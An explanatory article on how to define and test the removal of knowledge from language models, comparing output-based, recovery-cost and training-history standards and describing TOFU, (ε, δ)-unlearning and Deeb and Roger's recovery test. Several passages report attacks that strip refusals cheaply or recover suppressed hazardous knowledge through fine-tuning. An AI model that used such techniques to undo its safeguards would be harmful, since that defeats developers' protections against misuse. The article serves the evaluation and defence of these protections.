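# How to define the removal of knowledge from a language model: by its outputs or by the cost of recovery

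## What it means to say that a model no longer knows something

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from the start. A company may do this because a person has asked it to delete their data, or because its model can explain something dangerous. Afterwards, the company will want to say that the model no longer knows the information. People mean at least three different things by this, and the claim can be true in one sense but false in another.

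### How a model holds a fact

A large language model predicts what text should follow the text it is given. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, a developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the predictions are wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This cost is the main reason to use unlearning rather than remove the unwanted text and train the model again.

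A database stores an author's birthplace in an entry, and deleting the entry removes the fact. A neural network has no separate entry for the birthplace, because everything it has learned about the author is mixed with everything else in the same weights. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between computer scientists and privacy regulators, note that deleting a document from the training data therefore does nothing to a model that has already trained on it. They also note that a model can contain facts that appear in no document. If one text says that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another says that John's house is in Washington, a model trained on both may contain the fact that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, even though there is no single sentence to delete that states it.

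Fine-tuning follows pre-training and trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to fit a model to a task, such as taking medical notes, or to make it decline certain requests. It changes the same weights as pre-training, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Fine-tuning can add a fact to a model or stop the model from stating a fact it holds.

### Unlearning and its standard of comparison

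The forget set is the collection of facts or texts that the developer wants to remove from the model's knowledge. The usual standard of success is a never-trained reference, which is a second model trained in the same way but without the forget set.

Many unlearning methods are themselves a kind of fine-tuning. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the loss on the forget set instead. Since this tends to wreck the rest of the model, developers usually add a second term that keeps the loss low on the data they want to retain, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

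*L* = −*L*(forget set) + *λ* · *L*(retained data),

where *λ* sets how much the second term counts.

The formula rewards a model for predicting the forget set badly, whether the knowledge is gone from the weights or only suppressed, meaning it is still there but doesn't show in ordinary answers. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, and put gradient ascent under removal. They then review a growing body of findings that many methods intended for removal may work like suppression. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that the term "unlearning" is used too loosely. They would reserve it for attempts to match the never-trained reference on a precisely specified forget set, and would find other names for much of what is now called unlearning: training a model to say "I don't know",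 overwriting a true answer with a false one, scrambling the model's internal activity on certain topics, or putting a filter around a model without changing its weights.

For a large commercial model the never-trained reference almost never exists, because building it would cost as much as building the model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using fictional authors. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 of them, with 20 questions and answers about each, and Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on the profiles and named 2, 10 or 20 of the authors as the forget set. No other text mentions these people, so a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors is a never-trained reference, and producing it takes little compute. In the first attempt, GPT-4 chose the authors' details itself, gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes"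 and "whispers". A model familiar with these habits could have guessed many details about authors absent from its training data. Maini and colleagues then fixed birthplaces, birth years and other attributes in advance.

### One fact and four models

Take an invented author of the same sort: Sigrun Halvick, a novelist born in Valparaíso, Chile. Someone asks four models where she was born.

The *untaught* model has never trained on anything about Halvick. It goes by the name, which looks Norwegian, and answers Bergen.

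The *refusing* model learned the birthplace and still holds it in its weights, but its developer fine-tuned it to reply that it cannot share this information.

The *rebounding* model learned the fact and then went through unlearning. Asked where Halvick was born, it answers Bergen, as the untaught model does, and it also matches the untaught model on every other question about her that the testers think of. It is then fine-tuned briefly on her prizes and her parents' jobs, with no mention of her birthplace. After this training it answers Valparaíso, while the untaught model, given the same training, still answers Bergen.

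The *resistant* model also learned the fact and then went through unlearning. It answers Bergen both before and after the brief training. Teaching it the birthplace directly takes as many examples as teaching the untaught model.

Whether each of these models lacks the fact depends on which of three possible definitions we use. Under a definition based on outputs, the fact is gone if the model answers like one that never learned it. Under one based on recovery cost, it is gone if recovering it is about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. Recovery cost here means the least data, computation and skill needed to bring the knowledge back. Under a definition based on training history, the fact is gone only if the forget set played no part in producing the model's weights.

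| Model | By outputs | By recovery cost | By training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Refusing | Depends on the comparison | Present | Present |
| Rebounding | Absent | Present | Present |
| Resistant | Absent | Absent | Present |

The refusing model is hard to classify because its outputs can be judged by two standards. It passes if the only requirement is that the word "Valparaíso" never appears, but fails if it must answer as the untaught model does, since that model guesses and this one declines. Yoon and colleagues complain that many researchers apply the first standard in published evaluations while claiming to apply the second. A common score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply, and researchers treat a lower score as better forgetting. But the untaught model will sometimes be partly right by luck or inference, so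 a model that refuses everything can score near zero and be less like the untaught model than one that scores higher.

Judging by outputs and judging by recovery cost lead to different conclusions about the rebounding model, which produces the word "Valparaíso" again after fine-tuning. Someone who judges by outputs can reply that fine-tuning produced a new model, and that the claim of removal was about the old one. Someone who judges by recovery cost will point out that the fine-tuning text never mentioned Valparaíso, so the word must have come from the old model.

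The resistant model is harder still, because no test in the example distinguishes it from the untaught model; only the developer's records do that. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict definition behind this third view. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield different weights. Unlearning is exact when it yields the same distribution of weights as retraining without the forget set. The definition requires this match, "not agreement on a finite prompt set". Because this is a condition on a procedure, nobody can establish it by examining one finished model, however thoroughly. Whether that is a serious objection to the definition or its purpose depends on why one wants the knowledge removed.

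### Who can reach the weights

How much these disagreements matter in practice depends on what an outsider can do with the model. A person with query access can send inputs and read outputs. A person with weight access has the parameters and can change them. Bengio and colleagues set out a longer scale that includes a step between these two, where some companies keep their weights private but let customers change them by fine-tuning the model through an online service.

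If users can only ask the rebounding model questions, it will tell them that Halvick comes from Bergen. If one of them finds a phrasing that brings out Valparaíso, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. If the company offers fine-tuning, any customer with a file of facts about Halvick's prizes can recover the birthplace. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses control of the model. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after they are public. If the claim of removal turns out to be false, the company can therefore fix a hosted model but not the copies of a released one.

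In known cases, undoing such work has taken few resources. For models trained to refuse, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects cases in which researchers removed the refusals. One group did it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing, and another did it to a closed model through the company's own fine-tuning service. For unlearned knowledge, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Examples and steps are different units,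 so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is probably real.

This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to cover what they can do after malicious fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly argues that suppression works against people who can only query a model under standard conditions, but that only true forgetting would work against people who hold the weights. It describes true forgetting in large models as still unsolved. A company that never means to publish its weights also has some reason to care, since they might be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

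### Deleting personal data and withholding dangerous knowledge

Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, divides the reasons for unlearning into two kinds. The first is to revoke access, when someone wants their private or copyrighted data removed from the model. The second is to correct the model, for instance by removing knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Liu expects the first to require proof, because a person's rights are at stake. For the second, Liu thinks developers can often rely on evidence that the model is safe enough, as they do with other safety measures.

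The two can diverge widely if we change the example slightly. If Halvick was in fact born in Bergen, the untaught model gives her true birthplace without having trained on her data. If deletion means withdrawing her data from the model, there is nothing to withdraw, and the correct answer is not evidence against the developer. But if the fact is a step in preparing a pathogen, a model that works it out from ordinary biology is as dangerous as one that read it somewhere, even if its training data never included the step. Gray and Smith give a milder example of the same problem, in which an image model trained entirely on uncopyrighted pictures may still be able to draw a copyrighted character.

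Dangerous knowledge also lacks a natural forget set. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or a good part of chemistry too. Where to draw that line is a policy decision that a list of training documents can't settle. Even complete removal has a limit, because a capable model can use information that a user gives it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a prompt can supply the removed knowledge again.

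This suggests using training history as the test for personal data, and some test of what people can get out of the model for dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues propose something similar. They say data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. Suppression seems enough for a hosted model but not for a released one, where it lasts only until somebody fine-tunes it away.

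The first half fits European law less well than one might expect. EDPB (2024), an opinion of the European Data Protection Board on AI models, accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, but its test for whether a model counts as anonymous is whether anyone could obtain the data "with means reasonably likely to be used". That test is much closer to asking how hard the data is to recover than to asking how the model was trained. The board's draft guidelines from July 2026 go further in this direction. According to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it. If regulators apply that reasoning to models, the rebounding model might count as anonymous for a user who can only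 ask it questions and as personal data for one who can fine-tune it.

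## The case for judging removal by outputs

A user who can only ask the rebounding model questions learns nothing from it about Halvick's birthplace. People who judge removal by outputs therefore count the fact as removed, provided the model gives every possible reply the same probability as a reference model never trained on that fact. This must hold for every input, including trick questions.

### What the model would have said anyway

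The main reason to compare with a never-trained reference is that a model can answer forget-set questions correctly without having trained on the forget set. Suppose the forget set contains every text that states where Halvick was born, but the developer keeps an article about her walking to primary school along the harbour in Valparaíso. A model trained only on the retained texts might well answer Valparaíso. A developer who forces the unlearned model to say Bergen has removed an inference that never depended on the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that if the retrained model answers a forget-set question correctly, the unlearned model should too. The developer has to remove only the knowledge that training on the forget set added.

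Pushing a model below that level can also help someone guess what the developer removed, because they may notice that it gives the true answer less probability than an ignorant model would. Ignorant models can score well above zero. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B, before it was trained on text about their invented authors, already reproduced about 36% of the wording of the correct answers, presumably because the answers repeat much of the questions.

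### The formal definition and what testing leaves out

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, gave the comparison a mathematical form that researchers still use. It compares probabilities, since training involves chance. Let *U* be the model that comes out of unlearning and *R* the model that comes out of retraining without the forget set. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *S* of possible models,

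Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + δ, and
Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] + δ.

Unlearned models must have any given trait with nearly the same probability as retrained models. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a trait found in 10% of retrained models may appear in at most about 11% of unlearned ones, plus δ. If both numbers are zero, unlearning is exact.

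The sets *S* contain whole models, weights included, so the condition is much stronger than any test of answers. For example, let *S* be the set of models that answer Valparaíso after a brief fine-tuning on Halvick's prizes. If retraining rarely produces a model in *S*, unlearning must rarely produce one either. A procedure that reliably produced such models would therefore violate the definition, even if each of them, before fine-tuning, answered every question as the untaught model does.

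In practice, evaluators check far less than the definition requires. They look only at outputs, so they can't detect a difference that appears only after fine-tuning. They ask a chosen list of questions, so a model can pass and still answer Valparaíso to a question that isn't on the list. They also tend to have one unlearned model and one reference, whereas the definition concerns how likely a procedure is to produce different models. A good result covers only one model's answers to those questions and provides no estimate of ε or δ.

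### What users of a closed model can see

Someone who judges by outputs can accept the first of these losses and argue that it costs nothing when the model is closed. Neel and colleagues provide a partial precedent. Their method keeps the exact parameters private and adds random noise to every parameter before publishing the model. In one version of their definition, only the noisy published model has to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. The private parameters, which they call a "secret state", may fail the test. Neel and colleagues acknowledge that this requires extra trust in the security of the training system, but it allows more efficient deletion. (Their proofs cover only convex models, a class simple enough that training can't get stuck short of the best solution. Neural networks don't belong to it.)

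Neel and colleagues still publish parameters, but a company that keeps its weights and sells access to a chatbot publishes only text, so by the same reasoning only the text has to match. Its customers can't fine-tune the model, so they can't distinguish one that would quickly relearn the removed knowledge from one that was never taught it. Outside auditors may be in the same position. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, notes that they often lack access to a model's internal workings and training data, and have to verify unlearning by querying the model and analysing its outputs.

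This seems right as long as access stays closed, though even then the usual guarantee is incomplete. Neel and colleagues point out that it covers the model after deletion, but not what someone can learn by comparing that model with the earlier one. They cite work showing that an attacker who sees both models can sometimes infer whose data the developer deleted. A customer who saved answers from before the deletion might be able to do the same.

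### Why not ask whether the knowledge can come back?

Further training can teach a model almost any fact, whether or not it held the fact before. Maini and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B about invented authors in five passes through 4,000 question-answer pairs, which raised the overlap with the correct answers from 36% to 98%. If removal meant that no amount of training could bring a fact back, no model would qualify, not even one that had never been trained on the fact. This objection applies only to a recovery test that allows unlimited training. A test could still compare how much training the model needs to recover the fact with how much a model never trained on it needs to learn it.

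Measuring outputs also takes little compute. To score a model on TOFU's largest forget set, an evaluator computes the probabilities of six candidate answers to each of 400 questions, without training any model. Estimating the full distribution of models takes far more compute. Maini and colleagues mention a 2023 competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of a model, and they rule this out for large language models.

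Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, consider the view that a fixed set of questions is good enough when broader testing takes too many resources. They reply that such a test shows only that a model succeeded on that benchmark, and that asking in one other way can be enough to show the difference. The fixed test also takes few resources only if the tester already has a reference, which the maker of a large commercial model usually lacks.

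### TOFU's forget-quality score

TOFU's forget-quality score is meant to express, as a single number, how a model compares with a reference model never trained on the data to be forgotten. The score matters because many researchers rely on TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

The score starts from the *truth ratio*, which measures whether a model favours the right answer over wrong ones. For each question GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same format. If the right answer is that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong one might say romance. The truth ratio is

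*R* = (average of *P*(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)) / *P*(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length),

where the exponents stop long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If a model gives the right answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.25. A model with no idea should come out somewhere near 1.

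An evaluator computes this ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections. For each value *x*, it computes the fraction of ratios at or below *x* in each collection. Its statistic *D* is the largest difference between the two fractions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues use this p-value as the forget quality, so a high score is good, and they treat 0.05 as the usual threshold.

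The score gives the right result in clear cases. Maini and colleagues compared reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, none of which had seen the forget-set authors in question, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. A model trained on all the authors scored about 10⁻¹⁹ against the reference for the largest forget set.

A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference, which can happen because there is little difference or because there were too few questions. Maini and colleagues describe forget quality as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same, and this overstates it. At the 0.05 threshold, the test detects a difference only when

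*D* > 1.36 · √((*n* + *m*)/(*n* · *m*)),

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of ratios from the two models. The smallest forget set has 40 questions, so *D* can reach 0.30 before the unlearned model fails. With the 400 questions of the largest set, the limit is just under 0.10.

This affected the results when Maini and colleagues tested a Llama-2-7B that had never trained on any of the 200 authors. The model passed on the smallest set, with a p-value of 0.165, but clearly failed on the largest, with 0.003. These p-values imply a *D* of about 0.25 on the smallest set and about 0.13 on the largest. The failure also shows that a low score doesn't necessarily mean leftover knowledge, since this model knew nothing about any of the authors. It probably differed from the reference because the reference had learned the style of the answers from training on 180 other authors.

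The four original methods never scored above 0.01 with Llama-2-7B on the smallest set. Later methods do much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 on the same set, which corresponds to a *D* of about 0.10. The same *D* on the largest set would score about 0.04 and fail. On that harder set, Lizzo and Heck report 0.26 for their method, UNLEARN, with Llama 3. They also report that gradient ascent lowered the score from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²², so the model ended up further from the reference than it was before unlearning.

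A broken model can also pass. If it produces gibberish, it may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, and Maini and colleagues warn that its truth ratios can then match those of the reference. They therefore also report model utility, which is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of what the model should still know, so one measurement near zero drags the whole score down. A model that scores well on both has passed a reasonable test of its answers to these questions in this form. It may still fail on others. For example, Lizzo and Heck's Llama 3 passed in English but failed when they asked for the same facts in Hindi script. The scores also can't be used to determine whether the facts remain in the weights, which researchers at Microsoft have investigated in models with high forget quality.

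### A sharper comparison, and a problem with the reference

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) offers statistical tests that come closer to the formal definition. Several target local differences that older methods can miss. Ribero gives the example of a model that behaves normally except when prompted in one very specific way. One of the tests uses the *hockey-stick divergence*, the largest value of Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] − e^ε · Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] over all sets *S*. This is the smallest δ that satisfies the first inequality in the definition, and swapping *U* and *R* gives the smallest δ for the second.

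Ribero and colleagues tried this on a small image-recognition network that had to forget ten randomly chosen pictures. They produced 5,000 models with each procedure and compared them in groups of 500. Two of the procedures retrained the network without the ten pictures but changed one setting, either halving the length of training or using larger batches. With ε = 0, the hockey-stick test found a difference from the standard retrained models every time, both for these two procedures and for every unlearning method. With ε = 0.1, it flagged one of the two retraining procedures more often than it flagged most of the unlearning methods.

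| Procedure | Share of runs that differed from the retrained models (ε = 0.1) | Share of runs closer to the original than to the retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retained pictures | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning the neurons most active on the forgotten pictures | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Damping the weights most important to the forgotten pictures | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Training on random labels, then fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
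| Honest retraining, half as long | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest retraining, larger batches | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The test correctly detected a difference between the distributions. But there are many ways to train a model without the forget set, and the definition picks out only one. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds a related problem. It proves, for a simple regression model, that gradient ascent magnifies the differences between two models trained on the same data in different orders. After enough steps, they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

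Ribero and colleagues suggest that a better standard might be to match any one of the models that somebody could have trained without the forget set. Nobody has a practical test for this yet, so they use a relative test of whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the originals. Honest retraining now passes, while pruning and damping, which had nearly passed before, fail (last column of the table).

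The relative test also has a weakness, because a model passes if it is even slightly closer to the retrained models than to the original, and so may still hold much of the knowledge. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of the unlearning methods and caution against ranking them on these results. Nachez points out in *Machine unlearning* that Google has yet to validate the tests on language models, and it seems unlikely that anyone would train 5,000 copies of a large one.

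### Untraining and unlearning

Anyone who compares a model's outputs with those of a reference model must also decide which data to leave out of the reference's training. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two tasks that need different references. They use *untraining* for undoing the influence of particular examples, where the reference is a model retrained without those examples. They reserve *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour, where the reference is a model retrained without any example of it, including examples that the forget set may not contain. The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning describes what they call untraining.

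A model that classifies shapes can illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning. Its forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it learned from many other circles, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning circles and stars, it gets all of them wrong.

The more a model has memorised the examples in the forget set, the more untraining changes it. The memorisation score of an example is the probability that a model trained with it predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, since only a model trained on it would predict that label. If every example in the forget set scores close to zero and has little effect on other answers, the model doesn't need to be changed.

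Suppose that 200 papers in a model's training data explain how to make a toxin, and the developer has found three of them. A model retrained without those three still learns the method from the other 197, so the original model may need no change to match it. A model retrained without any of the 200 probably couldn't explain the method, unless it could work it out from general chemistry. An evaluator who uses the first retrained model as the reference will therefore approve a model that explains how to make the toxin, even though the statistics are correct. Triantafillou and colleagues warn about a similar mistake with membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in the training data. Such an attack might find no sign of the three papers in a model that can explain the method well.

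TOFU can't reveal this problem because its forget set contains everything the model learned about each forgotten author, which makes untraining and unlearning equivalent. Methods that work there may do badly when the developer has found only part of the material. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set was missing some of the corrupted examples.

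Triantafillou and colleagues class deleting a user's data as untraining, and in that case the developer can say which examples to leave out of the reference model's training data. They class removing dangerous knowledge, where the forget set is unclear, as unlearning. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out. In those cases the output standard has no definite reference model, even if the developer could afford to train one.

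## The case for judging removal by the cost of recovery

The output standard compares an unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) compare the unlearned model with the one that would exist if the unlearned fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, every training text said so, and the developer trained the model and unlearned the founding year in the same way. If unlearning removes the year, the weights should be the same in both cases, apart from chance variation in training.

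### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger write this condition as

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the right answer, *θ* is the weights after training and *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who thinks 1948 and 1949 equally likely is missing one bit of information. If the unlearned weights would settle the question, they contain that bit. If the condition holds, they are no help in choosing between the years, whatever anyone does with them.

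A model can fail the condition even if it never outputs the right year. Suppose the developer tries to remove the date by training the model to give the wrong one. The model now outputs 1949, but it would have output 1948 if the true year had been 1949. Anyone who knows the procedure can work out the right year from the wrong one, so the weights still hold the whole bit.

The condition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. It excludes the fact that the WHO is less than a million years old, which anyone could guess without the model's weights. It would also exclude Halvick's birthplace if the retained texts hinted at it.

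Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, had already proposed a similar condition for image classifiers. They imagine a network that recognises handwritten digits and must forget the number 9. Its developer could delete the output for 9, so that it only ever answers 0 to 8, but the network might still contain everything it had learned about nines. They prove that if the scrubbed weights have the same distribution as weights produced without the forgotten data, no calculation on the scrubbed weights, which they call a readout function, can extract anything about that data beyond what the retained data reveal. They chose to protect the weights because it was unclear how much an attacker could learn from inputs and outputs alone.

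### What a limited observer can extract

Nobody can measure this mutual information for a real language model. Estimating it directly would require training many models in each version of history, then comparing two distributions over billions of weights. The developer has only one model, trained in a world where the WHO dates from 1948. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that mutual information is notoriously difficult to estimate for data with many dimensions.

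Mutual information also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

Xu and colleagues therefore define *usable information*, which depends on what the observer is able to do. Let *F* be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The remaining uncertainty about *Y*, given some evidence *X*, is

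*H_F*(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*Y* | *X*) that any method *f* in *F* can achieve,

where *f*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability that the method gives to the true answer. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the evidence brings:

*I_F*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_F*(*Y*) − *H_F*(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose we have a collection of questions like the one about the WHO, each with two equally likely answers. Without the weights, an observer can do no better than give each answer 50%, so the uncertainty is one bit per question. If the best available method of reading the weights gives 90% to one answer and is right nine times out of ten, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the usable information is about 0.53 bits. If no available method beats 50%, the usable information is zero, even if an observer with better methods could read every date from the weights. When *F*,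 the set of available methods, contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Processing such as decryption can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect on an unlearned model. It may add no information about the WHO and still change the weights so that someone can get the founding year by asking. Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, as long as *F* isn't too complex.

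The result depends heavily on the choice of observer. A common choice is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal activity. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that information about the forgotten data often survives unlearning in a form that such simple methods can read. Two known attacks worked better on models in which they found more of this information, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71. But a probe can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activity on chosen topics, although carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge. They chose a stronger observer, one who can fine-tune the model.

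### Training on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger's test uses many facts in one model, so it doesn't require many models from alternative histories. It has four steps.

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another or from the rest of the training data. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and Pac-Man came out in 1980.
2. Split the facts at random into two sets, *T* and *V*, and unlearn both.
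3. Give an attacker the unlearned weights and the facts in *T*, and let the attacker fine-tune the model on *T*.
4. Question the model about *V*, the held-out facts.

Learning when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king. But the developer applied the same unlearning to both facts. If the unlearning only taught the model not to produce such dates, training that reverses the habit for Pac-Man may reverse it for Juan Carlos too. When the model then gets the held-out facts right, the information must have come from its weights, because the attacker never supplied it.

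The developer wants an unlearning method that leaves the attacker with as little as possible, even when the attacker chooses the best attack. Deeb and Roger express this as

*U*\* = argmin_*U* max_Attack E[Accuracy_*V*(Attack_*T*(*U*_*T*∪*V*(*θ*)))].

The innermost part is the model after both sets have been unlearned. The attacker modifies it using only *T*, and the evaluator measures its accuracy on *V*, averaged over random splits. The maximum is the accuracy under the most successful attack, and the developer looks for the method *U*\* that makes it as small as possible. Deeb and Roger mostly tried one attack, fine-tuning on *T*, so their figures are a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

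They summarise each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after training on *T*) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after training on *T*).

Both models get the extra training because practice with the question format can raise a score by itself. The questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25% and gives a recovery rate of at least 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 70%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing lowers the recovery rate to about 83%.

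### The 2024 results

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Three of their four datasets contain facts that the model had learned in pre-training:

- *Years* asks for the dates of major events of the twentieth century.
- *MMLU* is a well-known collection of exam questions. Deeb and Roger grouped its subjects into ten categories with little in common, using four for *T*, one for *V* and the other five to check that the model kept its other knowledge.
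- *WMDP-Deduped* is a reduced version of WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The original contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one had landed in *T* and the other in *V*, training would have given away the answer. Deeb and Roger removed such pairs aggressively and kept 785 of 3,260 questions.

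The fourth dataset, *Random Birthdays*, pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. No model could have learned these pairings beforehand, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

In each test, *T* had 628 questions and *V* had 157. The unlearning used ordinary sentences that GPT-4o had written from the questions, while the later training and scoring used multiple choice, so blocking only one format would do little to improve a method's score.

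Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model on every wrong answer to each question, and gradient ascent with a second term that protects retained data. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

The first two methods greatly reduced accuracy on the pre-training facts, and training on wrong answers reduced it less. After fine-tuning on *T*, all three models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on *V*. Even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on *Years* until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, they could still recover most of the dates. By their test, these methods had mostly hidden the facts. They tested methods available in 2024 on a fairly small model, so the result may not hold for every later method.

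A recovery test needs a control model that never learned the facts, to check that the test doesn't detect knowledge where there is none. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never learned the random birthdays and trained it on *T*. Its best score on *V* was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of that excess is probably due to selection. They tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result, so a model that was only guessing had many chances to score above 25%.

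They also made a control model that was known to hold the birthdays. They taught it the facts by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of the facts by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned them untouched. To make the hiding more selective, they trained the model to keep answering about other people's birthdays. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and stayed at 82% on the others. Training on *T* quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of selective hiding, although Deeb and Roger doubt that we can learn much about more natural cases from this artificial one. They expect the test could miss facts that a method had hidden one by one in different parts of the model.

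### The corrected result for random birthdays

In the first version of the paper, Deeb and Roger could also recover the random birthdays. Then a reviewer asked whether any names appeared twice. Some did, with different birthdays, because of a mistake in generating the data. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU. The findings about pre-training facts didn't change.

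A recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, even if the original model answered every question correctly. That is close to the 31.2% accuracy of the model that had never learned the birthdays. So the two methods may have removed these facts, or at least prevented this attack from recovering them.

The correction makes the test more credible in one respect, since the test doesn't find hidden knowledge wherever someone has used unlearning. But it casts doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, whose invented facts also enter the model through fine-tuning. A method could do well on them and fail on knowledge from pre-training, which is what developers usually want to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset of this kind. Its facts were also random and unrelated to the model's other knowledge, which might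 have made them easier to remove however the model had learned them.

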